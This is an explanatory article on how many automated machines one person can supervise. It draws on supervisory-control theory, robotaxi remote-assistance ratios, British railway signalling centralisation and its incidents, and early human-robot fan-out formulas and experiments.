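# How many automated machines one person can supervise: from railway signalling to robotaxi fleets and AI agents

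## What a supervisory span is and how it is counted

In several industries, people who once operated one machine from inside it now supervise several from a distance. This change tends to happen in two steps. First, the operator leaves the machine. A truck driver, for example, moves from the cab to a desk and drives the same truck using camera images. This may be safer, but each truck still needs one person. The second step saves labour, because the truck can do most of the driving itself and the person at the desk can take on more trucks, perhaps ten.

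A person's supervisory span is the number of automated units that person is responsible for at a given moment while on duty. A unit can be a train, a truck, a drone or a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver aboard). It can also be an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing code. A wider span lowers the wage cost per machine but leaves less human attention for each. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) consider one person per car uneconomical in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review of research on people who help driverless cars remotely. As of April 2025, aviation had no rigorous method for determining how many aircraft one person could safely supervise, according to a NASA contractor's announcement in The Manila Times, *Development of science-based framework to provide guidance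 on ratio of humans-to-UAVs* (2025).

### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contributed most to the theory of this kind of work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In the strict sense, a computer closes the control loop, which means it senses what is happening, acts, senses the result and acts again without waiting for a person. The person sets the starting conditions, receives information and makes occasional adjustments.

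The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. The cleverer the staff, the less the manager has to be involved. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the automatic doors.

Under direct control, by contrast, the person closes the loop. If a car drifts left, only the driver can notice and correct it, so the car keeps drifting if the driver looks away. Under supervisory control the person can look away for a while, which makes a span above one possible. *Humanwashing* (2026) also distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. Someone who watches status lights but cannot act on them is only in the information loop, which hardly counts as supervision.

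Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's job into a cycle of five activities: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments at very short intervals, intervenes and gives new instructions less often, and uses what was learned to improve planning only over long periods. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan lists six activities because he treats diagnosing a problem as a separate one.

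The mix of supervisory activities varies a good deal between industries. People who help robotaxis do little planning, while people who hand work to AI agents do a lot. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced software developers work with AI coding agents, then had them diagram how they supervised. The paper expands Sheridan's five activities to seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update assets (turn guidance the developer keeps repeating into reusable instructions). Sheridan's cycle does not list waiting and reviewing as separate activities.

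In their 1984 report, Sheridan and Hennessy already expected one supervisor to serve many machines. Later researchers used the term fan-out for an estimate of how many robots one person can keep working effectively. Sheridan and Hennessy also wrote that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system at once. The system therefore has to alert the supervisor to whatever needs attention, and a supervisor can easily overlook a problem that raises no alert.

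### Three jobs with one name

People use the word "supervise" for at least three arrangements, and much of the confusion about ratios starts there.

One kind of supervision is continuous watching, in which each supervisor follows particular units in real time. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes a version for road vehicles in which the operator observes how the vehicle drives, checks its diagnostics and may issue high-level commands, but cannot take over the driving. The span is easy to state because the supervisor could list the machines by name. The weakness of this arrangement is that the supervisor has to keep watching even when nothing is wrong, and people lose vigilance when a task demands sustained attention, as *Embodied Supervision* (2024) notes. The same paper points out that a person at the controls has an advantage over one who only watches, because the person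 who gave the command knows what should happen next and can notice when it doesn't.

In another arrangement, the request desk, nobody watches any particular vehicle. When the software cannot resolve something, it sends a request to a shared queue, and a free worker answers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's remote staff do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles, and the driving software can use their advice or reject it. In Sheridan's classic 1992 definition, quoted in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), the supervisor is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information", whereas a worker at a request desk receives nothing from a car until it needs help.

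The number of vehicles per worker at such a desk is an average over the whole pool. It depends on how often requests come in and how long each one takes. If better software halves the number of requests per vehicle, the company can double the fleet without hiring anyone or giving each worker more to do. News reports tend to obscure this. Waymo says none of its agents watches a set of cars, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described about 70 of them as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which suggests that each one watches more than forty.

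In the remaining arrangement, the unit runs to the end of its task or to a checkpoint, and a person then reviews the result. Developers often supervise coding agents this way, but they also use other methods. Park and colleagues cite a scheme with four forms of oversight: control before the start, joint planning, real-time monitoring, and review afterwards. Time matters less in review, because finished code can usually sit unread for an hour with no harm except delay. But reading it properly may take longer than answering a query from a robotaxi, and any error the reviewer misses stays in the code. A developer can start fifty agents in a few minutes, but the number they supervise depends on how much of the output they read and how carefully.

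So ratios from different arrangements cannot be compared. Suppose each person in a control room watches six machines, a request desk has one worker for every forty vehicles, and a developer runs ten agents. The desk worker may spend half the shift waiting for a request, while the person watching six machines can never look away, so the ratios don't show that the desk worker has the heaviest load or that the control room is outdated.

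Real control rooms also combine these arrangements. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a centre with two roles. A fleet manager monitors the whole fleet and assigns driving and assistance tasks to remote operators, who each attend to one vehicle. The fleet manager's span is therefore the whole fleet, while a busy remote operator's is one vehicle.

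Inconsistent vocabulary makes supervisory spans harder to define and count. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found that researchers and regulators use the same words for different jobs. "Remote management" covers driving, monitoring and assistance in a United Nations working document, whereas in one research survey it covers only non-driving tasks, such as dispatching cars or talking to passengers.

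Shi and colleagues propose to classify remote human input by what the vehicle does with it. If the input goes to the parts of the software that perceive the scene or plan a path, and the vehicle still drives itself, the person is giving remote assistance. If it goes straight to the steering, brakes and accelerator, the person is doing remote driving. The operator's equipment doesn't determine the category, since a vehicle could treat a turn of the operator's steering wheel as a hint about how to interpret the scene.

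Remote driving demands constant monitoring of the vehicle, so in practice a remote driver has a span of one for as long as the drive lasts. A remote assistant is usually free once they have sent their answer. But if the advice sends the vehicle into conditions that its software cannot handle by itself, Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must keep watching until the vehicle is through them. A worker can therefore go from answering to watching within a single request, which leaves one fewer person to answer the others in the queue.

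### One fleet, four ratios

Even within one arrangement, the span depends on which machines and which people are counted. A hypothetical robotaxi company owns 1,000 vehicles. At the time of the count, 600 are on the road and the rest are charging, parked or in the workshop. The company has 20 supervisors on duty at its request desk. It employs 90 supervisors in all, because round-the-clock cover takes several shifts and people have days off, holidays and training. It also employs 60 field staff, who drive out to cars that have a flat tyre or will not move.

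| Vehicles counted | People counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 owned | 20 supervisors on duty | 50 |
| 600 on the road | 20 supervisors on duty | 30 |
| 1,000 owned | 90 supervisors employed | about 11 |
| 1,000 owned | 150 supervisors and field staff employed | about 7 |

All four figures are correct. The figure of 50 is the nominal ratio, which is fleet size divided by supervisors on duty, whatever the vehicles or the people are doing. It is the easiest to work out from public statements, and it makes the technology look best because it includes cars standing in a depot. The figure of 30 comes closest to the supervisory span because it divides the number of cars that might need someone now by the number of people who might answer now. This ratio changes with the time of day. At four in the morning the same company might have 100 cars out and ten people at the desk, a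 ratio of ten to one.

The two lower figures are about labour. The figure of 30 is the right starting point for judging whether a stuck car will get a prompt answer, and 7 is the one to use for estimating how many jobs the fleet supports, though it leaves out cleaners and mechanics.

None of the four includes how often a car needs help. Suppose 20 supervisors oversee 600 cars, a ratio of 30 to one. If each car needs two minutes of a supervisor's time once an hour, the cars produce 20 hours of work every hour, and all 20 supervisors are busy without a pause. If each car needs the same two minutes only once a day, each supervisor works about two and a half minutes an hour.

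Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often their vehicles need remote help, and all seven refused to disclose it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Without that figure, an outsider who knows only the ratio of vehicles to operators cannot tell whether the operators are idle or overloaded.

Aviation researchers have had the same problem. They write the ratio as m:N, for m people who jointly manage N aircraft. A subgroup of the m:N Working Group (2025), a NASA-sponsored body with members from government, companies and universities, prefers m:E:N, where E stands for the exceptions that need a person. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, report the group's reasoning that workload depends more on the number of exceptions than on the number of aircraft. Commercial UAV News reported that the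 group's researchers now also look at traffic density, the size of the area and the person's exact role.

*Teams*, part of an online survey of research on humans and robots, mentions another approach, which is to ask how many people it takes to run a fixed number of robots efficiently if those people can hand robots over to one another. This suits a request desk much better, because no robot there is assigned to a particular person.

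### What holds the span down

An exception is an event that a person must handle because the unit cannot or is not allowed to do so alone. In a British trial described by Mutzenich and colleagues, a self-driving car stopped because it mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object. In other cases the unit could go ahead, but a rule reserves the decision for a human, as when a coding agent needs permission to delete data. Three things limit how many units one person can cover, and all of them involve exceptions.

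The most obvious limit is attention. To deal with an exception, a person needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening around the unit, what it means and what will happen next. A driver in the car builds this up along the way, but a remote worker who connects to a stopped car starts with none of it. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not give a cause. More units also mean that the worker has to do this more often. Too little work does harm as well. Saephan and Sadler cite research on drone operators whose performance fell when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time.

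Exceptions can also arrive together. Twenty supervisors can handle twenty stopped cars at once, and any others have to wait. That may hardly matter on an average day. But if a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city and 300 cars stop within a few minutes, there are fifteen for each supervisor. A company that set its ratio of cars to supervisors for an average day would then have too few supervisors just when people most need the cars out of the way.

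Response time is the time from a unit's request to a usable answer. It includes latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the unit and the supervisor, as well as the wait in the queue and the time the supervisor needs to take in the scene and decide. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The 29 seconds in the field trials is more than a hundred times longer than either latency, though the comparison is rough because the trials used different machines. Fractions of a second matter in remote driving, and Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. When a stationary car needs advice, most of the delay comes from the human supervisor.

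How long a unit can safely wait depends on its minimal risk condition, the safe state that a vehicle reaches by itself when it cannot continue, usually a stop off the road. A good one lets the problem wait in a queue instead of needing an immediate response, which allows a much wider span. But Mutzenich and colleagues point out that a car that halts in a line of traffic can become a hazard itself. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes incidents in which police or fire crews had to reach remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. Those crews were doing part of the supervising, but a company's ratio would not normally count them.

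## Railway signalling: from a box at every junction to regional centres

A signaller decides which train goes next and which track it takes. Engineers divide a line into sections, and under normal rules only one train may occupy a section at a time. The signaller sets the points, the movable rails that send a train from one track to another, and clears the signal that lets the driver go ahead. Signallers also answer the telephone when a farmer wants to take a tractor across the line, check camera images of level crossings before a train comes through, and close stretches of track so that people can work on them. Main-line trains in Britain still have a driver aboard, unlike the driverless ore trains at some mines, so the signaller supervises the routing but not the driving.

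In a nineteenth-century signal box the signaller did this by pulling levers. A lever moved a set of points through a long iron rod, or a signal through a wire. Rods are heavy, they rub against their supports, and they grow and shrink with the temperature, so beyond a few hundred yards a pull on the lever might not move the points all the way. The signaller also had to see trains go by to know where they were. Railways therefore put a box at nearly every junction, and the reach of the rods fixed its area, however little its signaller had to do. British Railways inherited about 10,000 boxes in 1948, according to Network Rail's *What happens to signal boxes when they retire?*

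Interlocking, which dates from the same century, is a mechanism, now often a computer, that stops a signaller from clearing signals for two conflicting routes. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, treat it as an early form of automated decision support. While it works, a signaller who loses track of the traffic will usually delay a train rather than cause a collision, which helps explain why one person could later take on much more.

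### How one signaller came to cover more track

Around 1900 railways began to move points with electric motors or compressed air, which replaced the rods. Electrical circuits in the rails detected trains and lit lamps on a diagram, so the signaller could follow trains that were out of sight.

On America's long single-track lines, a dispatcher telegraphed orders for each train to station operators, who handed them to the crews. In 1927 the New York Central Railroad introduced centralised traffic control on about 40 miles of line in Ohio. This let the dispatcher set points and signals from one machine, without operators to relay orders.

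British signallers worked mostly with levers until the 1950s, when entrance-exit panels arrived. The signaller presses one button on a track diagram where the train enters and another where it should leave, and the equipment sets the points and signals between them. The larger panel rooms of the 1960s to 1980s also had an "area controller", who sat at the back and made the bigger decisions about which train should wait, according to Rail Engineer's *National Operating Strategy unveiled*. Computer screens began to replace the panels in the 1980s.

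Screens made it possible to automate the decision as well as the movement. Automatic route setting software reads the timetable, sets a route for each train as it approaches, and decides which train goes first when trains run late. The signaller watches and steps in when a choice looks wrong, which is supervisory control in Sheridan's sense.

Britain still uses all this equipment. About 60% of its signalling locations had lever frames in 2020, just under a third relied mainly on panels, and the rest mainly on computer workstations, according to *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020), a study by the government's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of why signallers make mistakes. The workstation centres average about five workstations each, and some have up to 15.

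### Eight hundred boxes into twelve buildings

In 2010 and 2011 Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, drew up a plan to close nearly all of its 800 or so signalling locations and move their work to 14 operating centres. As Railnews reported in *4,000 jobs to go in Network Rail signalling revolution* (2011), the change would take more than two decades, cost about £1.1 billion and cut the signalling workforce by two-thirds, to 2,000. Network Rail expected to save at least £200 million a year by 2030. The rail union RMT refused to accept compulsory redundancies and asked for a shorter working week, more leave and voluntary retirement at 55. Network Rail said it aimed to avoid compulsory job losses.

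The number of centres soon fell to 12. According to Global Railway Review's *Network Rail's operating strategy* (2013), British Railways closed about 100 boxes a year in the 1970s and 1980s, but closures dropped to about ten a year after privatisation in the early 1990s. Network Rail planned to raise the rate to about 50 a year, so that 80% of the work would move to the centres within 15 years.

*Operations Development*, a Network Rail Consulting brochure from about 2013, gives a larger staff cut from a smaller starting number than Railnews does. The figures probably differ because the brochure counts "frontline operations" staff, while Railnews counts signalling staff, and because the brochure describes the later version of the plan.

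| Source | Signalling locations | Staff | Railway per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railnews, 2011 (plan) | 800 to 14 | about 6,000 to 2,000 | 3 times as much |
| Network Rail Consulting, about 2013 (plan) | 800 to 12 | 5,600 to under 1,500 | at least 3.7 times as much |
| RAIB, 2020 (actual) | about 500 | about 5,200 | little changed |

Replacing 800 boxes with 12 buildings means each building covers about 67 boxes on average, but a building with 15 workstations has at least 15 signallers when fully staffed. Supervisory span depends on the number of people, and cutting staff by two-thirds gives each remaining person three times as much railway on average. That increase doesn't necessarily require new automation. If three quiet boxes each keep a signaller busy for ten minutes an hour, one person could run all three from a single desk and still have half the hour free, provided the busy minutes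 don't coincide.

By 2020 Network Rail had merged signal boxes much more than it had widened the area each signaller controlled. It had cut the number of boxes and centres from 800 to about 500, but still employed around 5,200 signalling staff. That is 7% fewer than the brochure's 5,600, though the two figures may not cover quite the same jobs.

There seems to be no published total for 2025 or 2026. The number fell from 800 in 2013 to 500 in 2020, a little over 40 closures a year. If that rate continued, about 220 locations would be left in late 2026. At the older rate of ten a year, there would be about 435. The 2013–2020 rate is itself uncertain, because Rail Engineer put the number of signal boxes at nearly 500 at about the time the Manchester centre opened in 2014, though it may have counted differently. Network Rail was still closing boxes in November 2025, when it moved the work of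 two nineteenth-century boxes in Middlesbrough to one new workstation in York, according to Rail UK's *Railway signals in Middlesbrough now controlled from York after successful reliability upgrade*. But in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), wrote that it understands the company has stopped short of moving everything.

Several causes seem to have slowed the plan. It is seldom worth moving a box's work to a regional centre while its equipment still has years of life. Rail Engineer reports that Network Rail left five 1880s lever frames at Stockport until the late 2020s because they were sound and a new traffic system would improve little there. Merseyrail's control centre was to wait until the 2030s. Renewal has also fallen behind. In *Conventional Signalling and Obsolescence Management* (2023), the engineering consultancy GHD found that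 signalling equipment was reaching the end of its life faster than Network Rail was replacing it, and that staff in Network Rail's regions blamed shortages of money and supplies.

The Middlesbrough scheme cost £45 million for two boxes, whereas the 2011 plan allowed £1.1 billion for 800, or about £1.4 million each. These costs are not directly comparable, because the £45 million also paid for about six miles of new signalling equipment. Still, a company that can afford to move a box only when it renews the track equipment around it will move boxes slowly.

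According to RAIB, Network Rail began a programme in late 2018 to base decisions about centralised control more on what signallers can manage and less on business strategy. Network Rail's *GB Rail Network Operating Strategy 2020-2030* (2020) proposed to look at merging the roles of signallers and controllers, the staff who manage delays across a wider area, because new software was making it less clear who makes which decision. The unions were to take part from the start.

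### How much railway to put on one desk

A planner who sets the boundary of a workstation needs to estimate how much work falls inside it. Researchers at the University of Nottingham developed tools to estimate this workload with Network Rail between 1999 and 2008, according to the university's *Advances and Applications in Rail Human Factors*.

An assessor using the Operational Demand Evaluation Checklist counts infrastructure such as signals and level crossings, notes train speeds, and rates each item as high, medium or low demand. Planners can use the results to compare workstations, including those not yet built. For the Integrated Workload Scale, signallers rate their own mental workload from 1 to 9 at regular intervals, which shows peaks that an average over the shift would hide. Network Rail's toolkit also includes direct observation and assessments that break the job into tasks.

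The company uses these to work out how large an area one signaller can manage. If a desk proves too busy, the company can take away some of its work. At some locations a second signaller handles the level crossings from a separate desk, which reduces the first signaller's workload but means the two have more to coordinate. Many locations also allow each signaller only one line blockage at a time. A line blockage is a short closure that protects track workers, and most of the effort goes into setting it up and ending it. RAIB therefore considers several short blockages in a row much more demanding than one long one, so the number of blockages is a better measure of this part of the workload than how long they last.

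Planners cannot ask signallers how hard they find a workstation that does not exist yet, so they have to predict its workload. RAIB found that the prediction methods could not capture thinking, planning and monitoring, the parts of the job that grow when software takes over the button presses. The predictions may therefore be too low for the most automated workstations, which also cover the widest areas.

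That appears to have happened in some cases. ORR reports that Network Rail combined workstations in an operating centre and left a signaller with an unmanageable workload. The company had to use temporary measures until it found a permanent fix. RAIB recommended better measures of mental workload in 2020, but five years later ORR still considered that aim unmet. In an earlier attempt, *D-MOD Dynamic Modelling of Operator Demand*, Delamere, Lumby and colleagues (2016) extended a signalling simulator to model the demand on the signaller.

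A signaller's workload can also grow after the boundaries of the control area are set. Before a near miss at Dock Lane crossing in Suffolk in 2016, Network Rail had added telephones to several crossings in the area. Each one brought more calls to the same signaller, but none was reason enough on its own to change the area that signaller controlled. Network Rail told RAIB that it had responded with a procedure, in force since June 2019, under which local managers regularly reassess the workload at every location.

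### What automatic route setting does to the workload

Balfe and colleagues tested the effect of automation on six experienced signallers from a large London signal box. Each ran the same simulated stretch of railway three times. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they could use auto-routes, which send every arriving train down a fixed path until the signaller cancels them. In the third, an automatic route-setting system set most of the routes. Each run lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so the signaller had to send trains around it. The signallers rated their workload on the nine-point scale every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable over the whole run.

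| Way of working | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

The automation helped throughout. Even after the platform closed, signallers with automatic route setting reported less work than those setting routes by hand on an undisturbed railway. Their timetable scores also varied the least, although two of the six scored better with auto-routes.

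But their workload rose the most, by nearly two points, compared with a little over one in the other runs. Before the closure they could just watch, but afterwards they had to work out what was happening and take over part of the routing. Signallers who had been setting routes by hand kept doing the same task, though it was now harder. Balfe and colleagues connect this with "clumsy automation", which helps most when there is little to do and least when there is a lot.

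The experiment kept the area the same size, but a railway that wants to save labour would widen it. Suppose a manager sees that signallers with automatic route setting have a workload rating of 1.77 on a normal day, and widens their area until the rating is back at 4.40. The platform closure would then add to a workload of 4.40 instead of 1.77, and it would affect more trains. The low ratings therefore show that there is room to widen the area, but not how far, because the limit depends on the workload during the closure, in the second half of the run.

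The test also had only six participants and 15 minutes of disruption. The researchers kept telephone calls to a minimum so that they would not obscure the effect of the automation, but on a real railway those calls are a large part of what makes disruption hard to manage.

The same three researchers also watched 21 signallers at work in four real centres, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. Every five seconds, an observer noted what the signaller was doing. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time just monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. Most of the rest went on planning and conversations about trains. But the time spent on unrelated things ranged from 4% to 66%, and people at the same workstation at the same hour often behaved quite differently.

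Part of the difference was related to how well signallers understood the software. Those who intervened little were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The software doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it from experience. Those who can't will check and override it more often, which leaves them less time to supervise a wider area. The comparison was between only eight people who intervened little and five who intervened a lot, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that clearer software could let one signaller supervise a larger area even if the software's decisions were no better.

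Only three of the 24 sessions had serious problems, and 13 had none. The signaller will need some of the 22% free time when something breaks, so not all of it is spare capacity.

### When the signals fail

When signalling equipment fails, it fails safely: signals turn red and trains stop. This is the railway's minimal risk condition, and it deals very well with the immediate danger. To get trains moving again, signallers use "degraded working", authorising movements by voice, often past red signals. ORR points out that these procedures have few engineering controls and depend on people following the rules and communicating well. So interlocking, which made it safe to give one person a large area, helps least during these failures, when that person is busiest.

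In December 2017, a freight train broke down at Heaton Norris, near Stockport, and left two passenger trains waiting at red signals. The signaller, under growing pressure, told both drivers in turn to pass the signals. The points were still set for an earlier freight train and would send one passenger train across the path of the other. One driver noticed and stopped, but the other went through at 30 mph and narrowly missed the first train. The breakdown had created several exceptions at once, and one person had to handle them all. A wide span of control was not to blame, because the old lever-frame box covered only a small area.

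In August 2015, a signaller at a modern workstation in Lincoln had to deal with an equipment failure that affected two level crossings about two miles apart. An attendant had to operate the South Drove crossing on site. The failure also held a signal at red near the other crossing, Tinsley's, so the signaller had to lower the barriers there before letting any train past. The signaller made the arrangements at South Drove and gave the driver permission to pass the red signal, but forgot about Tinsley's. A passenger train went over that crossing before the barriers were fully down. The problem at South Drove had drawn the signaller's attention away from Tinsley's, an effect that laboratory experiments on switching attention have also measured.

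RAIB repeatedly found similar problems. Peaks in one task interfered with other tasks, and performance was especially vulnerable when a heavy load followed a quiet spell. Automatic route setting can add to the peak because it works from the timetable, so the signaller has to override it or hold it back when trains no longer match. Many signallers do this with reminders, which are software markers meant to keep trains out of closed track. They place them on signals to stop the automation from using a route. In the simulator, too, signallers used far more of these markers with automatic route setting than without it. The union has raised similar concerns about the extra work.

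RAIB also sorted 333 incidents by the type of box where they occurred. Lever-frame boxes made up about 60% of locations but accounted for only 19.5% of incidents. This does not mean lever frames are safer, because a workstation centre handles far more trains and has several signallers, and RAIB had no good figures for the traffic at each kind of location. More usefully, 178 of the 333 incidents involved line blockages. Automatic route setting routes trains, but a signaller still has to decide whether a stretch of line is empty and safe to close. In November 2014 a signaller at a workstation centre confused signals LR224 and LR244 and let five track workers onto a line that still had a train on it. They got clear two or three seconds before it passed at 102 mph.

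Network Rail and RAIB disagreed about what to do after such mistakes. The company selected and trained signallers for "non-technical skills" such as managing attention and staying calm under pressure. Of 19 industry investigations that RAIB reviewed, 15 attributed the incident to a slip or lapse by the signaller, and all 19 led to retraining, monitoring or development for that person. Eight also recommended other changes, such as to equipment or staffing. RAIB said that workload comes mainly from the work and that employers should change the work first. That seems right on the evidence of Lincoln and Dock Lane, because retraining doesn't reduce the number of crossings a signaller has to supervise.

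### Local knowledge

Moving a signal box's controls to a distant centre does not transfer what its signallers have learned about the area, such as how long a slow freight train takes to clear a junction or which corner of a crossing the camera shows badly. Network Rail research cited by RAIB suggested that only about half of such knowledge is in official documents.

Signallers rely heavily on local knowledge when they take telephone calls from crossings. Callers may use a local name for the crossing that isn't shown on the signaller's equipment, and they tend to underestimate how long they need to get across. At Bagillt in Wales in 2018, someone asked to cross with a "wagon", which turned out to be a 60.5-tonne articulated vehicle. On some lines the track sections are so long that the display shows only roughly where a train is, so signallers use experience to judge whether there is time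 to cross. A signaller who covers a wider area has more crossings to know and deals with each one less often.

The design of the new desk can make up for some of this or make it worse. At Hockham Road in Norfolk, a train hit a tractor in April 2016 after a shift supervisor overlooked the train and let the tractor cross. Network Rail had given the new workstation fewer screens than the signallers requested or an ergonomics assessment recommended, and ORR considers the poor overview of the area a contributing cause. After the accident, Network Rail installed more screens than the signallers had requested.

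Training also helps, but it takes time. Before the Middlesbrough move, each York signaller did 72 hours of training, with simulator practice, and visited the old box, according to Rail UK. In 2020, RAIB recommended that Network Rail study what experienced signallers know and build it into training for everyone. *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from ORR about the RAIB report of the same name, lists that recommendation as closed.

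The need for local knowledge also limits what a railway can gain by putting its signallers in one room. A signaller with a quiet desk can help a colleague who has three failures at once only if they know the colleague's area. The same problem arises if a whole centre goes out of action. Rail Engineer notes that connecting the controls to another building is not technically hard, but that finding qualified people to take over there is one of the harder problems.

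## The first formulas for how many machines one person can handle

Network Rail's planners decided how large an area each signaller should control desk by desk, by counting signals and crossings and asking signallers how busy they felt. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah looked for a general formula to calculate how many robots one person could run from a few measured times. They had search and rescue in mind, where one person might send several robots through a damaged building to look for victims.

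### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its operator sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. While it is moving, the operator can ignore it. A robot's performance usually declines the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

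Suppose the neglect time is nine minutes and the interaction time is one minute. After a minute with the first robot, the operator has nine minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough for one-minute visits to nine others. Then the first robot is due for another visit and the round starts again. The operator can therefore keep ten robots going, the first one and the nine that fit into the gap. In general:

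fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich get the same result from the share of the operator's time that each robot takes. Here each robot takes one minute in every ten, so the formula allows at most ten robots, and an operator supervising that many has no free time.

Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes would raise the fan-out to 19, and so would halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. Improving the interface can therefore help as much as making the robot more autonomous. But the two times affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that could work alone for long periods if its operator wrote the instructions in formal logic. Writing them might take so long that the operator had less time for other robots. A longer neglect time also doesn't always mean more useful work. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore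 it for longer, but it also reaches its goal later.

### Testing the formula in a maze

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the formula with simulated robots. They first measured neglect time without human operators, by putting a robot at a random point in a maze, giving it a random goal, and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too long to match the results when people ran the robots. Videos showed that people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. They also gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them to get around small obstacles. And a robot often keeps moving while its operator is dealing with it, so neglect time and interaction time can overlap.

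Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot works throughout the interaction, because activity time then equals neglect time plus interaction time. A car works while its driver controls it, but the driver can hardly neglect it, so activity time and interaction time are almost equal and the fan-out is about one. A factory robot stands idle during a day of setup and then runs for months, so its fan-out is very high.

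To measure fan-out directly, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted at regular intervals how many were moving. Another method is to add robots until the team gets no more done, but this takes many runs with each number of robots.

In the main tests, groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze. The tests offered cash prizes because some earlier participants had collected their pay without trying very hard. There were three types of robot, all with the same controls. The "simple" robot stopped at the first obstacle, the "bounce" robot could work its way around small ones, and the "plan" robot detected obstacles within a certain distance and planned a path between them.

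| Robot | Obstacles in maze | Activity time | Fan-out | Activity time ÷ fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Better robots and emptier mazes both raised the fan-out. The last column is an indirect estimate of interaction time, which Olsen and Wood could not measure directly because most of it happens in the operator's head. If the formula is right, this estimate should depend on the controls and stay the same for all three robots. Within each maze, the differences between robots were not statistically significant. The estimate rose by 25% to 46% when a lower screen resolution forced people to scroll around the maze.

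This supports the formula less strongly than it seems to. The average number of robots moving must equal the number of commands per minute times the minutes each command keeps a robot moving. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average time between commands, whatever the operator was doing in between. In the experiment, people gave commands to clever robots at about the same pace as to simple ones, and each command kept a clever robot moving for longer. The results can't separate the time operators spent interacting with robots from the time they failed to notice that a robot had stopped.

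Olsen and Wood also found that the formula was too simple. When they made the bounce robots five times faster, the fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, as expected, but the estimated interaction time also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Their explanation is that a person with fewer active robots spends less time choosing which one to help and working out what it was doing. If so, interaction time would rise with the number of robots, and a fan-out calculated from the interaction time for a single robot would be too high.

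The task can also limit how many robots are useful. When all the robots started in one corner, they got in each other's way. Near the end of a race, people used fewer robots because few targets were left. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation.

### Mixed teams and the standard of work

The formula assumes identical robots with separate jobs. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) extended it to mixed teams. Under the extended formula, one operator can handle a team if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others.

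Suppose an operator has four of the robots from the first example and adds a fifth, which needs two minutes of attention after every three minutes alone. Visiting the other four takes four minutes, so the fifth would be overdue and the team fails the test. But the operator could manage all five by visiting the fifth robot twice in each ten-minute round, and would still have two minutes left over. The test is too strict for teams like this because it assumes the operator visits each robot once per round.

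Crandall and colleagues also showed how much fan-out depends on the performance required of the robots. They had 40 people run simulated robots while doing arithmetic or guiding a second robot, so that each robot was left alone for a set time. After 30 seconds alone, robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. Robots that people steered by joystick, or told which way to turn at the next junction, were at or near zero. A manager who accepts 30% of capacity can leave the waypoint robots alone for much longer than one who insists on 50%, and will therefore calculate a higher fan-out for the same robots and people.

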